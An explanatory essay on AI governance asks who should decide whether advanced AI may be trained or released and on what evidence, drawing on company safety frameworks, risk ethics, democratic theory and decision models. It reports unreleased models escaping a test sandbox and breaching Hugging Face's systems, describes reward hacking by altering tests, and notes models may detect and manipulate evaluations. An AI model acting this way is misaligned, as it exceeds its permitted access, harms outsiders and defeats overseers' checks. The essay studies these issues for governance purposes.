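# Who should decide whether advanced AI systems may be built, and on what evidence

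## What it means to permit an AI system, and who does so now

Whether a company may build a very capable AI system is a central question of AI governance, the study of how companies, states and international bodies steer AI development. The question is pressing because developers can make their models more capable without being able to show that people will keep control of them. As of December 2026, the developer usually decides. Proposed alternatives include outside audits, government licences like those for medicines and nuclear reactors, and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

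In August 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to decide whether to keep training its models. Unreleased OpenAI models had recently broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, as its own rules define it, in Astra, a model still in development. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in part of the company's training. Its largest planned run remained on hold while staff ran smaller ones to gather more evidence that the models behave as intended. OpenAI itself decided to pause and would decide when it had enough evidence to continue.

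### From training to release

A large AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. In the first phase, a computer adjusts the weights over an enormous quantity of text until the network predicts well what comes next. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing software, a grader (often itself a program) scores each attempt, and the training process shifts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers test what the model can do and how it behaves along the way. Employees then begin to use it inside the company, often as an agent that writes code and runs experiments, some of them for the next model. Finally, the company releases the model, either by offering it to customers over the internet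 or by publishing the weights for anyone to copy.

An authority could require permission at four points in this sequence: before training, before internal use, before release and after release. These points differ in how much the authority can know and how much harm a refusal can still prevent.

Before training, there is no model to test. Whoever decides must rely on the developer's plans, results from smaller models and the developer's record. This evidence is thin, but a refusal at this stage prevents everything that might follow. Before internal use, testers can examine the model itself, though by then a thief could steal the weights. A decision before release can draw on far more evidence, including weeks or months of use by the company's own staff. After release, evidence is available from millions of users, and permission means the power to restrict a model or order its withdrawal.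 That power does little if the developer has published the weights, since nobody can recall the copies.

The Hugging Face breach shows the weakness of checking AI systems only at release, although release is the natural place for a check because it most resembles the sale of an ordinary product. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was measuring its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards so that the tests would show their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Models that OpenAI had not released therefore harmed an outside company during the testing that would inform a decision to release them.

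### Why developers cannot show that a model will stay under control

Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour that scores well, but the score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. If a model is asked to repair a program and graded on whether the program passes a set of tests, it can get full marks by repairing the program or by altering the tests so that the broken program passes. If the grader doesn't detect the difference, training reinforces altering the tests as readily as repairing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI lists it, with deception and unauthorised access, among the behaviours that become more dangerous as models gain abilities such as hacking.

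Better graders help, but the developer also needs to know how the finished model will behave in situations that training did not cover. Researchers can interpret parts of a network, but they cannot yet work out from its weights how it will behave in a new situation, as an engineer can work out from a bridge's design how it will behave under a new load. They therefore depend heavily on tests, and a model may behave differently when it can recognise a test. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expects to go on meeting its own standard for models that might commit sabotage, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not guarantee this, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

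The outcome that most concerns researchers is loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The Hugging Face breach was far smaller than that, but it shows how a precaution can fail when it depends on a forecast of a model's abilities. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

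### How a technical difficulty becomes a question of authority

Firms often try out products whose performance they cannot prove, and few people question their right to do so as long as they bear the losses. With advanced AI, much of the possible loss falls on outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. In the severe cases that the companies themselves describe, the outsiders would be most of the world's population, including people who never used the product and whose governments have no power over the company.

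The developer also judges its own work, and it earns money by going ahead. It can calculate what it gives up by being cautious. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers, on top of the delays to research. The benefits of caution go largely to other people and never appear in the company's accounts. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell of Harvard University describe a similar gap in the regulation of medicines in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They write that a regulator probably sets a higher bar for bringing a product to market than the firm would set for itself, so firms test more than they otherwise would. Competition widens the gap, since a company that waits may lose its position to one that does not.

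There is still a case for leaving the decision with developers, whose staff know the models best and can act fastest. Under OpenAI's new procedure, teams that receive a highest-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they cannot, the company expects them to halt the activity. No ministry works that fast. OpenAI's pause in August also shows that a company will sometimes make a considerable sacrifice without an order from outside. Speed and knowledge are reasons to give developers the duty to stop, but giving them the final say on whether to continue requires a further argument.

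Who has the final say matters so much because the evidence is inconclusive. If tests could prove a model safe or dangerous, an honest company and an honest regulator would tend to reach the same decision. Without proof, the decision depends on the burden of proof, the rule for which side loses when the evidence does not settle the matter. An unclear result allows the model to go ahead if critics must prove danger, but stops it if the developer must prove safety.

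Two decisions from 2026 show AI companies choosing for themselves how to treat doubt about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. When OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, it treated the doubt as sufficient reason for stricter monitoring. It did not conclude that the model had reached the critical level until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged in the same notice that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The doubt led Anthropic to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, but Anthropic did not treat it as a crossing, so the full requirements attached to the threshold did not apply. Both ways of treating doubt are defensible,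 but no one outside either company chose between them.

### Licences, approval and three separate questions

The usual remedy for a firm that judges its own case is to require permission from someone else. A licence is an authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. It need not depend on a test, and many fishing licences require only a fee. Approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, is more demanding. A regulator requires a firm to carry out tests before it takes a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Both the testing and the power to refuse are necessary. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report certain test results to the government, but it was not approval regulation because it gave no official the power to refuse. Sometimes firms need permission in practice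 although no law formally requires it. This is called de facto licensing.

Arguments about such schemes tend to run together three questions that have separate answers:

- **Who decides?** This is the question of authority, the right or recognised power to make a decision that binds others. Candidates include the company, an independent auditor, a national regulator, a legislature and an international body.
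- **How much evidence is needed?** The evidence threshold fixes how strong the case for safety or danger must be before the decider permits or forbids, and the burden of proof covers the cases that fall short.
- **What makes the decision acceptable to those it binds?** A decision has legitimacy if the people affected have reason to accept it even when they disagree with it.

Who should decide, what limits to set and what evidence to require are separate questions. A scrupulous company might demand stronger evidence than any regulator and still have no standing to accept a risk on behalf of people in other countries. An elected government could have that standing but decide badly because it lacks staff who understand the tests. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. One can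 agree with that proposal and still ask who should set the limits and what evidence would prove that a developer had kept within them.

### Who decides as of December 2026

In the United States and the European Union, the developer decides at most of the four points. No general law requires a developer to get a licence before it trains a frontier model (a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best existing ones) or uses one internally. The developer also ordinarily decides whether to release a model, although governments intervened over particular models in 2026. After release, the developer monitors its model and can restrict or withdraw it, while courts and regulators can act under general law once something has gone wrong.

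Companies make these decisions under safety frameworks that they write and publish themselves. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying such models at an acceptable level. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. The frameworks have also shaped legislation in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, also serves as the document required by California's frontier AI law. That law makes developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk but lets them decide whether to proceed.

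A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities in advance and the precautions each one requires. The developer tests for each capability, and if the model has it, the precautions must be in place before the next step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level in a category such as hacking until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

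Anthropic's policy relies more on argument and less on fixed lists of precautions. For models that could sabotage the work around them, it recommends that a developer make a strong case that the models will not do so in ways that raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. This resembles a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given setting. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report with its evidence and reasoning. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. The board and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other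 developers' models pose much of the same risk anyway. If Anthropic finds that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so the public account can come after the decision.

A company can rewrite the framework that binds it. Anthropic's 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The 2026 rewrite separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic explains that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI loosened its rules in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, where it had previously ruled out anything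 above "medium" risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI replies, in effect, that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company will not keep. Both may be right, and together they suggest that a voluntary framework holds only as long as the company can keep to it without falling too far behind its rivals. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the 2025 version does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI is therefore free to decide case by case how much evidence is enough.

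Outside scrutiny of AI companies is growing, but the reviewers have no veto. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff would examine its safety work from within, under the terms set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said that the assessors had narrow assignments, could not see the company's internal messaging and in some cases needed OpenAI's involvement before having substantive conversations with employees not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if its Trust asks for one, or if the report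 covers models able to automate AI research and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the risk. The reviewers may publish their disagreement but cannot stop the model.

Employees are another check, but they depend on the company for their jobs. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed a week earlier wrote to its oversight bodies that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak openly and work with outside experts. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, call the freedom to do so "itself an essential safety mechanism". Theirs is one side of a dispute, but employees depend on the company regardless of who was right about the dismissals.

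The companies do not defend the present arrangement as permanent. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but conceded that AI cannot yet match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. The same month, OpenAI committed to pushing for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Anthropic goes further on who should decide, recommending in its policy that third parties determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are good enough.

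## Philosophical arguments about who may accept a risk for others

Experts may be unable to remove some doubts about the safety of AI. In *Science and trans-science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, described factual questions that researchers can state precisely but that no feasible study would settle. He called them trans-scientific, and asked how much say scientists should have when a public decision depends on such a question.

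### Where scientists' authority ends

One of his examples was low-dose radiation. Standard-setting bodies had accepted yearly doses of around 150 millirems for some members of the public. If harm rises in proportion to the dose, such a dose would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Researchers would need about 8 billion mice to confirm so small an effect with 95% confidence. Another example was a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers can trace how failures of separate parts might combine, and may estimate the chance of an accident at one in 10 million per reactor per year. But they cannot prove that they have thought of every way a reactor can fail. Measuring the rate directly would mean running a thousand reactors for 10,000 years.

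Weinberg concluded that different people should answer different parts of a question about technology. He used the supersonic airliner, which governments were then debating, as an example. Scientists could settle by their usual methods whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer. The question of how the aircraft's exhaust would affect the ozone layer was partly trans-scientific, and he thought a formal hearing, with rival experts and cross-examination, might help there. The decision whether to build the aircraft at all was a choice between values and belonged to politics. In the last two cases scientists have no special right to the final word, but they have a duty to tell the public where their knowledge stops. He thought they often neglected this duty. In the dispute over low-level radiation, for example, neither side would quite admit that the question was unresolvable.

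Ordinary science can answer parts of the AI question, such as whether a particular model can break into a particular computer system. It looks less able to answer whether a very capable model has some way of escaping control that nobody has thought of, which is more like the reactor question. This is also harder to study, because a model, unlike a reactor part, may behave differently when tested, and the test itself can harm outsiders, as it did at Hugging Face.

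In a letter to the journal that published *Science and Trans-Science*, a reader objected that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The difference matters a good deal for AI. Nobody knows whether any method, such as a better way of reading a network's weights, will ever show whether a model is safe. If one will, there is a case for waiting until it exists, but if none will, waiting won't provide an answer, and someone must decide despite the uncertainty.

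### Imposing a risk without consent

People may take large risks with their own lives, but a company that builds a dangerous system risks other people's lives, and the obvious remedy is to require those people's consent.

Nobody could meet that requirement even for driving. The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that every driver slightly raises the chance that someone else in town will die. If every resident had to agree, each could veto the others and nobody could drive. An absolute right not to bear any risk from other people's actions would also rule out driving, so the right must sometimes give way, but it is hard to say when. The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing it stops violating anyone's rights. He doubted that any cut-off would be credible, because the tradition he was discussing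 condemns even the theft of a pin.

One alternative to requiring consent is to add up the expected harms and benefits, but this ignores who bears the risk. Suppose someone must expose either one person to a 90% chance of death or a hundred people to a 1% chance each. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so adding up harms favours putting nearly all the danger on one person, which many people would think unfair. Another alternative is to ask what people would agree to if they did not know their place in society. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would maximise average welfare. Applied to AI, these answers conflict over whether to accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for large enough benefits. Harsanyi's rule would allow it, while a rule based only on the worst outcome would not.

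In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a prima facie right against exposure to risk, meaning a right that holds unless a good enough reason overrides it. He argues that a fair exchange can override it. For example, one resident may drive near another because the other may do the same, and both benefit from a world with cars. People face different risks and want different benefits, so the exchange need not be like for like. On his account, a person's exposure to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable social practice of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

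Requiring universal consent and banning all imposed risk fail for AI as they do for driving. Eight billion people cannot each have a veto over a training run, and even a translation program carries some small risk for others. Hansson's criterion is more useful because it distinguishes between kinds of AI risk. Faulty code and bad advice from a chatbot resemble traffic accidents because many of the people who bear the risk also use the technology, and courts can order compensation. Loss of control is much harder to justify under the criterion. A handful of companies would impose the risk on nearly everyone else, who could impose nothing comparable in return, and the companies' owners would have a larger and more certain share of the gains. People can also revise traffic rules after a bad year, but if they had permanently lost control of AI, they could neither revise the arrangement nor compensate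 those it had harmed.

Supporters of rapid development can answer that caution imposes risks too. Patients may die of diseases that a more capable system would have helped to cure, and nobody asked for their consent either. The right Hansson describes only partly answers this objection. It protects people from what others do, and a company that decides not to build a system does nothing to those patients. But a government that forbids the company to build it does act, and owes them a justification.

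### Expertise, democracy and liberty

Someone has to judge whether a practice of risk-taking is fair and then impose that judgment on people who disagree. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what could give anyone that authority.

Joseph Raz based authority on its service to the people who obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that, on his view, one person normally has authority over another if the other would act better on reasons they already have by following directives than by relying on their own judgement. The directive then replaces the person's own weighing of the matter. This makes a good case for expert regulators, because the developers who must obey them under a licensing system already have strong reasons not to endanger the public. If a regulator judges the danger better than a developer does, the developer will act better on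 those reasons by complying.

Stephen Darwall objected to Raz's account of authority by pointing out that a client might grow richer by following a financial adviser's every instruction, but does not owe the adviser obedience. Raz could reply that people may choose not to pursue wealth, whereas a developer may not choose to disregard other people's lives. For AI, the greater problem is proving that the expert judges better. Bridge inspectors have a record that others can check, but nobody has a record of judging correctly whether a system far more capable than people will stay under control.

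*Authority and Expertise* adds that an expert's authority is meant to make up for the failings of those who obey, so it lapses if obedience brings back very similar problems. A regulator that took its staff, tests and evidence from the companies might well share their blind spots. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, makes the related point that, for people outside a field, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. In his example, someone who has checked a revolver and concluded that it is empty could still reasonably say no if somebody pointed it at their head and asked to pull the trigger.

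David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2007) he calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may operate mainly because the patient has consented, but most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other justification. Estlund holds that this justification must be acceptable from every point of view that is not, for example, crazy or vicious. Claims to expertise rarely meet this standard, because sensible people disagree about who the experts are. AI is a clear case, since researchers with similar training disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

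Estlund argues that fairness alone does not justify majority rule either, because tossing a coin is also fair. In his view, a democratic procedure has to do better than chance at finding good answers. He compares it with a jury trial, where a proper verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, because trials are a reasonably good way of finding out who is guilty.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best", when true, is a better reason than "because there are more of us". Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections to rule by experts would defeat the case for democracy too. Caplan's reply is strong where outsiders can check who knows best, but they cannot yet check this for the control of advanced AI. Democracy can also be defended on grounds other than the quality of its decisions. When people must live under one rule and disagree about what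 it should be, giving each an equal vote treats them as equals. Anyone who then ignores the result claims a greater right to decide than everyone else.

That defence leaves open who should have a vote. Under the all-affected principle, everyone significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, the political theorist Robert Goodin argues that electorates with geographical borders made sense when people mostly affected their neighbours. States and companies now affect people far away, so the reasons for sharing power with neighbours also apply to distant strangers. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* says that without such a say, people in one country may experience another country's democratic decisions as tyranny. Goodin proposes a higher tier of government, with limited powers, in which everyone affected across borders could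 vote.

A severe loss of control could affect every living person, so the all-affected principle would give everyone alive a say over the systems that might cause it. It could not give future generations a say. The principle was originally meant to set the boundaries of electorates, but *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that it cannot do this on Goodin's expansive reading, which the paper considers the only coherent one. Also, if interests are the basis of the right to take part, it is not obvious that people with very different interests at stake should have equal votes.

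Developers can appeal to liberty instead. The English philosopher John Locke held that all adults have an equal natural right to freedom, so none is naturally subject to another's commands. On this view, a company needs nobody's permission to write and run software, and anyone who wants to stop it must first show that the software will harm others. This requirement protects inventors from officials and majorities who merely dislike what they are making. Goodin, although he strongly favors wider voting, agrees that majorities may not intrude on a private sphere.

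The appeal to liberty assumes an answer to who should carry the burden of proof. The people at risk have an equal right to freedom, and a developer that exposes them to grave danger has made an important decision about their lives without them. Requiring them to show harm first may be asking for the impossible, since the evidence may not exist until the harm has happened. A developer required to prove safety would be no better placed, because, as Weinberg observed, no finite experiment can prove that something is totally harmless.

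### What each possible decider lacks

A developer is free to risk its own money, and its staff and investors can accept risks for themselves. But it lacks standing to accept risks for anyone else, however well it knows its models, and it has a financial interest in whether those risks are accepted.

An expert agency can satisfy Raz's test if its staff judge better than the companies. On the democratic account, however, its authority comes from elected representatives, whose decisions it carries out. It can therefore judge whether a model meets a safety standard but cannot decide on its own how much risk the public should bear. It also needs independent knowledge. Weinberg reported a complaint by Professor Harold Green about American reactor hearings. Members of the public were usually less well informed than the company applying for a licence, and Green believed the regulator's staff took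 the company's side. Many applicants, however, found the staff's reviews slow and frustrating.

A legislature can choose between values, and citizens have reason to accept its choice even if they voted the other way. It lacks technical knowledge and usually works slowly. It also answers to one country's present voters, but its decision may endanger people in other countries and people not yet born.

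Weinberg favoured adversary hearings for trans-scientific questions because a court hears both sides and can make experts admit what they do not know. However, he thought such hearings were better at testing a witness's honesty than their competence. Courts must also wait for someone to bring a case, often after the damage is done, and they have no general mandate to set the level of risk for a society.

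An international body comes closest to representing everyone affected, but it would lack a world electorate and would depend on states to enforce its decisions. Goodin's discussion of school and water boards also implies that one person, one vote may be unfair in a body that deals only with AI. It is fair in a parliament because voters with little at stake in one matter have more at stake in another, and these differences roughly balance over many matters, but they may not balance on a single subject. Weighting votes by people's stakes would encourage everyone to exaggerate what they have at stake.

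Randomly chosen citizens, as in a citizens' assembly, have no company to defend or election to win. Like jurors, they could hear rival experts before reaching a view. Random selection is fair, but fairness alone would not give the panel authority, since Estlund's coin toss is also fair. Its authority would have to come from the quality of its deliberation. The rest of the public would not have chosen the panel's members and could not vote them out. If the members all came from one country, they would also represent only some of the people at risk.

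Each candidate lacks something that another has, which is a reason to divide the decision. For example, a legislature could set the acceptable level of risk, an agency with its own experts could apply that standard, and a court could hear challenges. This would still leave out people in other countries.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer were honest and careful, leaving each to decide alone would be dangerous. Suppose five developers could each build a system that is in fact dangerous. Each wants to build it only if it is safe, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one builds it. If the five vote and obey the majority, the system goes ahead only if at least three make the mistake, which has about a 0.9% chance of happening.

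*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any one of several agents can undertake an initiative alone. The most optimistic agent's judgement then decides whether it goes ahead, and the more agents there are, the more optimistic that judgement is likely to be. This happens even without greed or bias. It resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. In the paper's general model, each agent estimates the initiative's value with some random error. If the true value is V, the number of agents is N and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one agent wrongly thinks a harmful initiative worthwhile is 1 − F(−V)^N. With normally distributed errors and a true value one standard deviation below zero, that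 chance is about 50% with four agents.

It matters a great deal whether a rule lets one optimist go ahead or lets one pessimist stop everybody. The table is based on five hypothetical developers whose errors are independent. Each has a 10% chance of judging a dangerous system safe and a 10% chance of judging a good system dangerous.

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous system goes ahead | Chance that a good system does not |
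|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may build | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

If all five must agree, each has a veto. A dangerous system is then approved only if all five are wrong at once, but a good one is blocked 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can defeat a resolution. The right rule depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. A veto is easier to justify when a system might cause permanent loss of control than when it might give poor medical advice.

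These figures assume that developers err independently, which is unlikely because they train models in similar ways and may rely on similar tests. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw in the tests causes all five to err, and that each developer also makes separate errors that bring its overall chance of error to 10%. The chance that at least one builds the dangerous system falls from 41% to about 28%, because mistakes tend to coincide. For the same reason, the majority's chance of error rises from 0.9% to about 5%. If all errors were shared, both figures would be 10% and voting would not reduce the risk. A second opinion is therefore most useful when it comes from people who use different methods, and a regulator that repeated the developers' tests would add little.

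Developers could also correct for the curse without a vote. Each would assume that it was the most optimistic of the group and ask whether the system still looked safe. In one version of the model, a lone agent should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but each of four agents should go ahead only on an estimate of at least one standard deviation. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that whether agents are subject to the curse depends on how they reason. But the correction requires developers to hold back when their own evidence looks good, and competition pushes them to go ahead.

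People who act alone have also done a great deal of good, as *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have disagreed. They suggest that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones. They add that if earlier societies were too deferential to authority, the curse may have helped to correct this. A society can withstand many failed experiments if it can recover from each, so the case for acting alone is weakest where the harm from a single failure might be permanent.

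A vote among developers would reduce the danger, but the voters would be a skewed group. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people cannot undertake a project because they judged it harmful and so never acquired the means. A vote among companies at the frontier of AI would leave out anyone who had declined to join them over safety concerns, along with the billions of people the result might affect. National licensing can restrain companies within one country, but if each country decides for itself, the one that judges the system most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

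## How strong the evidence must be

Whoever has the power to permit an AI system will usually have to decide while some doubt about its safety remains. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the possible gains and losses, and on whether better evidence is coming.

### The break-even risk

Let p be the chance that a system is dangerous. Building it brings a benefit B if it is safe and causes a loss L if it is dangerous. The expected value of building it, meaning the average result over many such decisions, is (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive only when p is below B/(B + L). If the loss equals the benefit, the system is worth building at any risk below 50%. If the loss is 100 times the benefit, the risk must be below about 1%.

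A company and the public can reach different answers from the same evidence, even if the company is careful and honest. Suppose the company would collect 20 of the 100 in benefits but bear only 200 of the 10,000 in losses, because it cannot lose more than it owns. It would break even at a risk of about 9%, nine times the break-even risk for society as a whole.

The formula's result is only as reliable as the values put into it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to raise this to 1,400. The gain is then 1,360 years and the possible loss 40, so launching superintelligence raises average life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, that threshold would fall to 33%. Bostrom also leaves future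 generations for later work. Counting them would make extinction far worse, but would not make a delay of a few years worse to the same degree. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, and compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery. Unlike that patient, whoever launches superintelligence would be deciding for everyone.

### What waiting is worth

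Even when the risk is below the break-even figure, it may be better to wait and learn more before building. With the same benefit of 100 and loss of 10,000, and a risk of 0.5%, building now is worth 99.5 − 50 = 49.5. If a year's delay reduces the value by 5 but allows a test that would reveal the danger, waiting is worth 99.5 − 5 = 94.5. There is a 99.5% chance that the system passes and the developer builds it; otherwise the developer abandons it and loses only 5. Without such a test, the developer would face the same gamble a year later, and waiting would be worth only 44.5.

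| Chance that the system is dangerous | Build now | Wait for the test | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99 | 95 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 49.5 | 94.5 | 0 |
| 5% | −405 | 90 | 0 |
| 96% | −9,596 | −1 | 0 |

With these figures, skipping the test makes sense only if the risk is below 0.05%, about a twentieth of the break-even risk. At a risk of 0.5%, even a test that caught only one dangerous system in ten would make up for the delay, provided it never failed a safe one.

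Economists worked out the general principle for land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher 1974) considers a planner who may develop a natural area now or later but can never restore it. If the planner will learn more about the consequences in the meantime, a calculation that uses only today's averages undervalues preservation by an amount Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. In the example above it is 50, the difference between the value of deciding after the test (99.5, before subtracting the loss from delay) and the value of deciding on today's odds (49.5). On Arrow and Fisher's account, an irreversible step can still be justified, but it must meet a higher standard than a reversible one. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) later emphasised that the option to postpone is valuable only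 because the decider expects to learn something.

The result also assumes that the information will arrive whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accept that the case for some building is stronger if only building can produce the information, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. But they think people can usually study environmental damage without causing it, and that a great deal depends on how much building is needed to get the information. Researchers can study how to control AI using existing models, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable ones. That is a reason to build the smallest and best-contained system they can learn from, just as an oil company can drill an exploratory well without committing itself to pumping out the whole field.

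In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates how productive safety research must be for a delay to achieve its purpose. He models a leading AI company that must keep the monthly risk of losing control below a ceiling and must not fall more than 12 months behind its fastest schedule, in case a rival overtakes it. In his main scenario, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. The research then takes about 17 months, within the 30 that the schedule allows. If it were half as productive, it would take 34 months and the company could not meet both limits. Gan based the pace of research on forecasters' judgements, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces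 the risk.

In Bostrom's timing model, the longest delays make sense when safety progress is fairly slow but real. If safety improves quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it barely improves, people die of ordinary causes while the delay achieves little. Someone who proposes a pause therefore needs to say what people will learn during it.

### Mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals

An authority can err by approving a dangerous system or by refusing a safe one. The public usually notices a mistaken approval, since there are victims, news reports and lawsuits. The people who would have benefited from a refused system may never know it was possible. *AI's Future*, a Law & Liberty essay against AI licensing, predicts that officials would refuse too many systems, because they would take the blame for any trouble a licensed company caused but hardly any for an innovation that never appeared.

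This warning is fair for licensing in general, but it fits frontier AI less well. A developer denied approval would be a rich company with a finished or half-finished product, and it could point to foreign rivals selling something similar. Harm from an approved model may also be hard to trace, for instance if the model subtly weakens the security of software it writes. An official could therefore face more pressure to approve than to refuse.

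Approval can be modelled as a decision about when to stop collecting evidence. The mathematics goes back to Abraham Wald, who asked in the 1940s when a statistician testing goods should accept a batch, reject it or examine another item. Daniel Carpenter applied this approach to drug regulation, modelling an agency that repeatedly chooses between approving a drug and waiting for more evidence. Because the agency cannot easily withdraw an approval without damaging its reputation, it keeps waiting even after the drug begins to look better than nothing.

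In Carpenter's models the agency decides when to stop, but in practice the firm pays for much of the research and may give up. Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani study this conflict in *Research and the Approval Process* (2019). If the evaluator sets a very high standard, a firm with a good product may abandon its research before meeting it. If the standard is low, the firm stops as soon as it meets the standard. They find that leaving the decision to the firm can be best for society when research is costly enough. This gives some support to light regulation of ordinary software, but little where the possible loss is enormous and falls on outsiders, because even very expensive research is then worth doing.

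### The precautionary principle

People who mainly fear mistaken approvals often appeal to the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a mild version at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This version permits early action but does not assign the burden of proof. A stronger version places that burden on anyone who wants to introduce a new technology.

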